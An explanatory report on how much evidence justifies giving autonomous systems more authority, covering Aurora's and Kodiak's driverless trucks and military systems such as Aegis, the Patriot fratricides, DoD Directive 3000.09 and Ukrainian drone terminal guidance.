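Aurora's safety case supports its main claim, that its trucks are acceptably safe on public roads, with five narrower claims. These cover normal driving, behaviour when something fails, the correction of known problems, foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and whether the company can be trusted. Supervised miles are good evidence mainly for the claim about normal driving. A main computer might not fail even once in three million miles, so engineers have to make it fail on purpose and check that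 the backup brings the truck to a stop.

In October 2024, Aurora postponed its driverless launch from the end of that year to April 2025 because it hadn't finished this work. A promotion rule should delay a launch when evidence is missing, and this one did, even though Aurora set it for itself. Aurora ran its first trip without anyone in the driver's seat in late April 2025. It at first limited the trucks to daytime on the Dallas–Houston route, then added night driving that summer and a route from Fort Worth to El Paso in the autumn. California's rules for driverless testing would have required 250,000 supervised miles for each addition.

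In May 2025, soon after Aurora began running trucks with the driver's seat empty, it put an observer in the seat at the request of Paccar, the trucks' maker, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, said that the observer wasn't necessary for safety and that the software would still do all the driving. Aurora kept counting the trips as driverless. In July 2026, it began running second-generation trucks without observers.

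By June 2026, Aurora had driven about 440,000 driverless miles. An observer sat in the driver's seat for nearly all of that distance because the observers had returned in May 2025. If Aurora submits these miles to the California DMV, the agency might therefore count them as supervised driving.

### What an observer adds

An observer who can reach the controls may prevent a crash. They may also notice things the sensors miss, such as the smell of an overheating brake, and can help after the truck stops. Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put warning triangles on the road, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. In October 2025, regulators temporarily allowed Aurora to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

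The observer's protection against driving errors is much less certain, because staying alert is hard when a machine rarely fails. It also depends on the observer's instructions. An observer who is told to brake at the first sign of danger is effectively supervising the truck. If told to leave the controls alone, the observer adds little beyond roadside help.

For Paccar, the observer could be worth having even if they never touched the wheel. A truck maker whose prototype part fails on a motorway faces lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and having a person in the seat makes the decision to let the truck operate easier to defend. Reassuring Paccar matters because Aurora can't run the trucks without a willing manufacturer. But Paccar's confidence isn't evidence that the truck drives better, and neither is removing the observer.

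Aurora could separate the two effects by publishing how often observers touched the controls and what replays of those cases showed. Readers can't tell from the mileage total alone whether the observers never intervened or prevented several crashes.

The July promotion also introduced new trucks with second-generation hardware, and Aurora had planned to use vehicles from a different manufacturer, International. The earlier miles still provide evidence about route planning and behaviour in traffic, but much less about new sensors or another truck's brakes and steering. In California, the change of make alone would have required another 250,000 miles with a safety driver.

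### Kodiak began where there was less to hit

Kodiak has hauled freight on Texas motorways with safety drivers since 2019, but it first removed the driver in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of west Texas and New Mexico. Around the end of 2024, its trucks began delivering sand there without drivers for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies oil wells. The trucks drove on private, mostly unpaved roads, at low speed and with little other traffic.

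Aurora mostly kept the route the same while it reduced supervision, whereas Kodiak reduced supervision first in a place where mistakes would do less harm. The same company can therefore have driverless trucks in the oilfield and supervised ones on the motorway. Kodiak's approach is a good way to learn how to run a truck with nobody on board, including how to detect a burst tyre and how long it takes to send help.

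The oilfield record is weaker evidence for motorways. Dust and unmarked roads can make sensing harder in the oilfield, but a truck there rarely has to merge or react to a car that cuts in at 65 miles an hour. Its stopping distance is also much shorter at low speed, so a detection that is early enough in the oilfield may be too late on a motorway. California's minimum distances include only miles driven on public roads, so Kodiak's miles on private roads don't count towards them.

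Kodiak has also expanded to new places under supervision. In April 2026, it completed a programme on Interstate 70 with partners in Ohio and Indiana, its first operation outside the southern states, according to Cannon. This exposes the system to different weather and roads before trucks run there without a driver. The most useful result would be a list of situations that had not come up in Texas, because the Texas record is not a reliable guide to them.

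### What the truck miles can show about crashes

In early 2026, after about 250,000 driverless miles, Aurora reported no collisions that it attributed to its driving system. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out collisions with other causes. Human crash rates normally include every reported crash a vehicle is involved in, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to count the trucks' crashes the same way.

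Even a completely clean record over 440,000 miles would leave a lot of uncertainty. Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers is about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so an average human driver would expect 0.84 crashes over that distance. Assuming that crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the chances of having none are:

| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Expected crashes in 440,000 miles | Chance of none |
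|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.42 | 66% |
| The same | 0.84 | 43% |
| Twice | 1.67 | 19% |
| Four times | 3.34 | 4% |

A clean record would therefore be good evidence that Aurora's trucks don't crash four times as often as human drivers, but it couldn't show that they crash less often. Aurora would need about 1.6 million miles without any crash to show with 95% confidence that its trucks' rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles. The human figure covers all vehicles and all kinds of road. If drivers on these motorways have half as many crashes per mile, the required distance doubles to about 3.2 million miles. A growing fleet could cover that fairly soon, as long as Aurora doesn't keep changing the trucks.

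Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are more than 600 times Aurora's total in June. Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's stake in the result warrants some scepticism, but the independent study described earlier also found a reduction in crashes, of 68%. Together the two studies are strong evidence against Finn's claim that the taxis show driverless vehicles to be unusually dangerous, but much weaker evidence that driverless trucks are safe. Most of Waymo's experience comes from light cars on city streets, and avoiding crashes at intersections is little evidence that a 36-tonne truck can stop for a queue of traffic beyond the next bend.

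## Military robots and weapons

A regulator can describe a truck's stage of autonomy mainly by who is driving. A military machine usually needs a longer description because, on a single mission, it may navigate alone, search for targets under supervision, recommend a target to an officer, and be unable to fire without approval.

### One machine at several stages

Three systems show how differently armed forces divide work between people and machines. Two are weapons in use, and the third is a jet the US Air Force is still testing.

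| Function | Ukrainian attack drone with terminal guidance | US uncrewed combat jet, as planned | Aegis warship in its most automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot, until the machine steers the last stretch | Machine, under supervision | Crew |
| Surveillance | Pilot, sometimes with software that marks objects | Machine and people | Machine |
| Choosing the target | Pilot | Machine may recommend, a person decides | Machine, within rules the crew has set |
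| Use of force | Pilot commits the drone, machine completes the strike | Machine, after a person approves | Machine, unless the crew stops it |

Each function needs its own argument for promotion to greater autonomy, because functions differ in the harm their errors can cause and in the evidence available. Attacking the wrong target can kill people, whereas a navigation error may mean losing a drone. Targeting also has the weaker evidence, because an air force can log thousands of hours of navigation in peacetime but hardly any decisions to fire at a real enemy.

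The functions also depend on one another. If an enemy feeds a drone false satellite positions, its software may correctly recognise a truck but report it 300 metres from its actual position. A good record for recognising targets is therefore reliable only when navigation also works.

### The modes of Aegis

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and links their radar, computers and missiles. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four modes in his 2018 book *Army of None*:

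| Mode | What the crew must do | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Choose the target and work through the engagement | Recommending |
| Semi-Auto | Decide to fire, with the computer doing more of the preparation | Acting on approval |
| Auto SM | Take one last action before launch, with most steps automated | Acting on approval |
| Auto-Special | Stop the system if it is about to make a mistake | Acting under supervision |

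The crew also writes "doctrine", the rules that set which objects each mode applies to. A rule might cover anything that flies below 30 metres, moves faster than 250 metres a second, heads for the ship and doesn't answer a friend-or-foe signal. The crew can prepare different operating limits for a crowded strait and for open ocean. A separate switch blocks every launch, whatever the software is doing.

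A captain can give the Aegis combat system more or less autonomy within seconds, and does so based on the threat rather than the system's record. A ship's radar may first detect a sea-skimming missile at about 26 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in less than 90 seconds, and one travelling at 850 metres a second covers it in about 30. If four of the faster missiles arrive together, a crew that approves each interception has at most seven or eight seconds per missile.

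The case for Auto-Special is therefore that waiting for approval would probably be worse. That can justify a promotion, but only while the attack lasts. A ship that stays in the mode afterwards still risks shooting at the wrong aircraft, even though the danger that justified the risk has passed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

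The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that someone must therefore approve each strike, though many people read the requirement that way. Horowitz used to run the Pentagon office that handles requests for review under the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), human judgment can mean decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and the US government holds that the appropriate level can differ even between functions of one weapon. Designers can therefore stage autonomy by function under this phrase, but an inspector couldn't fail a design on the phrase alone.

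Under the testing rules, testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input. The military must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly if unwanted behaviour appears in service.

After a weapon's first operational tests, any change requires new testing to confirm that its safety features still work. If an update adds an operating state, testers have to examine the weapon's behaviour in that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require repeating operational tests on the whole system.

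Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. A new version must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. This list is better than California's for driverless trucks, which leaves out new software.

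The exemptions are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews, and neither do supervised weapons that strike equipment to defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks. Aegis largely fits the second exemption when it intercepts missiles. The directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft, so engineers can develop an aircraft's autonomous flight without following the directive's rules until there are plans to arm it.

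The deputy secretary of defence can waive the remaining reviews in cases of "urgent military need". A law for the 2026 fiscal year now requires that Congress be told of each waiver.

The directive also contains no number comparable to 400 hours or 500,000 miles. It assigns one official to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A missile interceptor and a scouting robot should have different thresholds, but without published thresholds for each, outsiders can't tell whether a weapon passed easily or barely.

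### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and calls for standard testing methods. Annual reviews make sense for technology that changes this quickly, as long as the revisions don't treat testing as an unnecessary barrier.

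US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about this. He warned that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what protection there would be if the Pentagon shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own rules, which Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rules would put the existing review process into law and require weapons to have a means of intervention and to keep records of how they selected targets. They would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be the closest thing to a shared track record, since people testing one weapon could learn from near misses with another. The bill's path through Congress was uncertain. The bill would also give much of the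 work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### From a simulator to a dogfight

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. The experiments that led to its AI dogfights began in simulation. In an August 2020 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights.

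The program had two advantages it would not have in real combat. It was given its opponent's exact position, and it could make head-on gun attacks that pilots' training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. Although the result was good evidence that software could learn to manoeuvre, it did little to show that anyone could safely fly near it.

In December 2022, AI programs flew the real X-62A for more than 17 hours over several flights. Safety pilots in the cockpit could take control, and the aircraft's established computers could disengage the experimental software. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

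By September 2023, the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The X-62A then fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA announced the fights in April 2024. It said that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during them, but didn't say which side had won.

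This sequence is close to a model for granting a system more autonomy, because the team removed one protection at a time and kept a person able to intervene. But 21 flights is a short record. Even if none had needed a safety pilot, the true share of flights that would need one could still be as high as about one in eight, at 95% confidence. The evidence for the final version is weaker still, because most flights were not dogfights and the software kept changing. The flights justified more flights with safety pilots, but they did not test whether the software could decide whom to shoot.

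### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the Air Force is developing uncrewed jets that would use such software to fly alongside crewed fighters, carry missiles and take some of the risk. In April 2024, it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first designs. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A on 31 October. Anduril said that its jet followed a planned mission and controlled its own flight from the first test, with a person supervising but nobody steering it manually from the ground.

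These flights tested the aircraft and basic navigation. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had added separate mission software, from Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A and from Shield AI on the YFQ-44A. This software decides how to carry out a task, such as searching an area or holding a position beside a fighter. A common interface is supposed to let the Air Force replace one company's mission software with another's. After a replacement, earlier flying hours would still be evidence about the engine and flight controls, but less so if the new software turns the aircraft harder or uses the brakes more.

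Air Force officials have said that a person will decide when the jets use weapons. A jet that engages only targets a person has selected counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior reviews. The pilot who gives approval may be flying a fighter at the time, so testers would also have to check how well pilots can judge a proposed target while under attack.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system had been in use for years when it killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a US battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

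Britain's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot's criteria for identifying these missiles were broad enough to fit many types, and nobody had narrowed them to the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The battery was working without its normal links to headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

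The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but the training had focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the board, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

People decided to fire at the Tornado, so a rule that someone must approve each launch would not have saved its crew. The F/A-18 case involved automatic mode more directly. According to Scharre, a false missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising that the battery was set to fire automatically, and it fired once they were ready.

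In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board judged eight engagements successes and one a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

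With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low error rate was dangerous. Several batteries might observe each flight, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations. At one wrong classification per million, two million observations would produce two errors on average. The nine interceptions were evidence of how well the Patriot hit missiles, but they provided hardly any information about how often it would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

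The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new displays, software and training. It also noted that the friend-or-foe system had repeatedly performed poorly in exercises. Better records alone would not have prevented the deaths, because the military already had evidence of that fault and had not fixed it.

### A record against an opponent who adapts

Unlike a warehouse forklift, a weapon faces an enemy who studies it and changes tactics to make it fail. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% after six weeks of Russian adaptation. The shells had not got worse, but the Russians had deliberately changed the conditions in which they were used. A clean record is a guide to future performance only while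 conditions are stable.

To show with 95% confidence that its software picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 strikes, an army needs to check about 3,000 strikes and find no wrong targets. If the enemy introduces new decoys every six weeks, the army has to complete and check about 70 strikes a day to reach that total before the earlier results are outdated. Ukraine may fly enough drones to do this, but a country at peace has no strikes against a real enemy to check.

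Exercises can supply more cases, but they differ from war in ways that affect the results. Pilots keep a safe distance, the organisers know who is taking part, and civilians aren't fleeing along the same road. A separate team can play an enemy who jams radios and builds decoys, as the directive's testing rules imply, but a real enemy may use tricks the team didn't think of.

Secrecy then limits who can check whatever evidence exists. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The military has good reason to hide a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, but the public can't tell whether the reviews are strict or even whether they happen. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the senior review, and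 suggests that either no programme had qualified or the Pentagon had issued waivers.

### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine still depend on a radio link to a pilot. If jamming or a hill cuts the link, most of these drones crash or drift off course. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. One small attack drone can take three to six people to operate, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides on the strike.

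With terminal guidance, software controls only the last part of a drone's attack. The pilot flies towards a vehicle, marks it on the video and commits the drone. The software then tracks the vehicle in the camera image and steers into it, even if the radio link is lost. Bondar reported in 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and crews may save the better drones for easier targets, but a large improvement is plausible given how the guidance works.

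Because a person has chosen the target, the US directive would normally treat such a drone as semi-autonomous. The directive's definition depends on how the military intends to use the weapon rather than on everything the weapon can do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses weapons that could act autonomously but that the Pentagon fields as semi-autonomous by policy. This policy rightly separates what a weapon can do from what it is permitted to do, but a changed setting or a software update may be enough to let the weapon act autonomously.

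Terminal guidance is also unusually hard to supervise. It matters most when the link has failed, so the pilot can't stop the drone if a bus pulls in front of the target. The impact also destroys whatever the drone recorded. The intervention count for those seconds would be zero however badly the software performed. A strike can therefore serve as evidence of the software's performance only if another drone films it or somebody inspects the site later.

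CSIS finds that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission on its own. Russia has come closest with its V2U. The paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that finding, so it is safer to say only that Russia has come closest.

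Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Both armies fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools in flight. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits range and can snag, and each drone still needs a pilot. This option is a reason to ask, for each mission, whether a better connection would be enough without giving the machine authority over the target.

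### Whether a person should approve each strike

Bondar and Mande argue for more autonomy sooner, writing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They believe Russia learns from every engagement, and that the United States can keep up only if it starts experimenting in its own exercises now. They also want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that assigns targets to many drones. This change would strengthen oversight, because such software can make the lethal decision while the drones only carry it out.

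The military need for autonomy is clearest when a person has already picked the target or the target is an incoming missile. It is weaker for software that chooses people to kill. Speed matters there too, but a mistake can't be undone, and it is hardest to collect evidence that the software can distinguish a fighter from a civilian or from a soldier trying to surrender. The US government has argued that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties by making strikes more accurate. It may help strikes hit the chosen point, but that doesn't show that the software chose the right target.

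People who want human approval for every strike argue that a person has to apply the law to the particular case and answer for the result. Anthropic, an AI supplier, took a related position when it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercion. Anthropic said it refused partly because current models weren't reliable enough, an objection that better evidence could in principle answer.

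Human approval protects people only if the approver has the time and information to refuse. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds approving each target proposed in Gaza by a system called Lavender. Israel's military disputed the account and said that analysts examined targets independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they had too little time to judge the targets, and the automation bias found in experiments would make them even less likely to reject a wrong one.

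A third position is that some weapons should be illegal whatever their record. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. The committee wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. This works like the permanent caps on care robots, which stay in place however many hours a robot performs well.

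The main difficulty with banning weapons that attack without human approval is enforcement. An inspector can count missiles but can't see from outside whether a drone will wait for approval, and an army can change whether it does overnight. A ban could still affect what companies sell and what officers dare to order, even if nobody could fully verify compliance. Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates may be easier to check afterwards than its software.

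### A new US command and the UN talks

The United States is organising for much wider use of these weapons. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law.

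The command's approved mission is to bring the services and industry together to build cheap uncrewed weapons rapidly and in large numbers, and to adapt them. A single command could collect failure reports from every service in the same format, which would help with short and scattered records. But the mission as quoted covers speed, scale and cost and doesn't mention testing. If the command's leaders are judged on how many drones they field, the testers will need to be independent of them.

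In Geneva, a UN group of experts finished three years of work on autonomous weapons on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the group's final report as significantly watered down, but reports that a record number of states favour negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a new treaty, had called on governments to start those negotiations in November in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

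The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that states reached an agreement on 21 November, and quotes the chair, Julien Thöni, as saying that the 128 participants would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement is weaker and leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The talks work by consensus, so any country that builds these weapons can still block the text.
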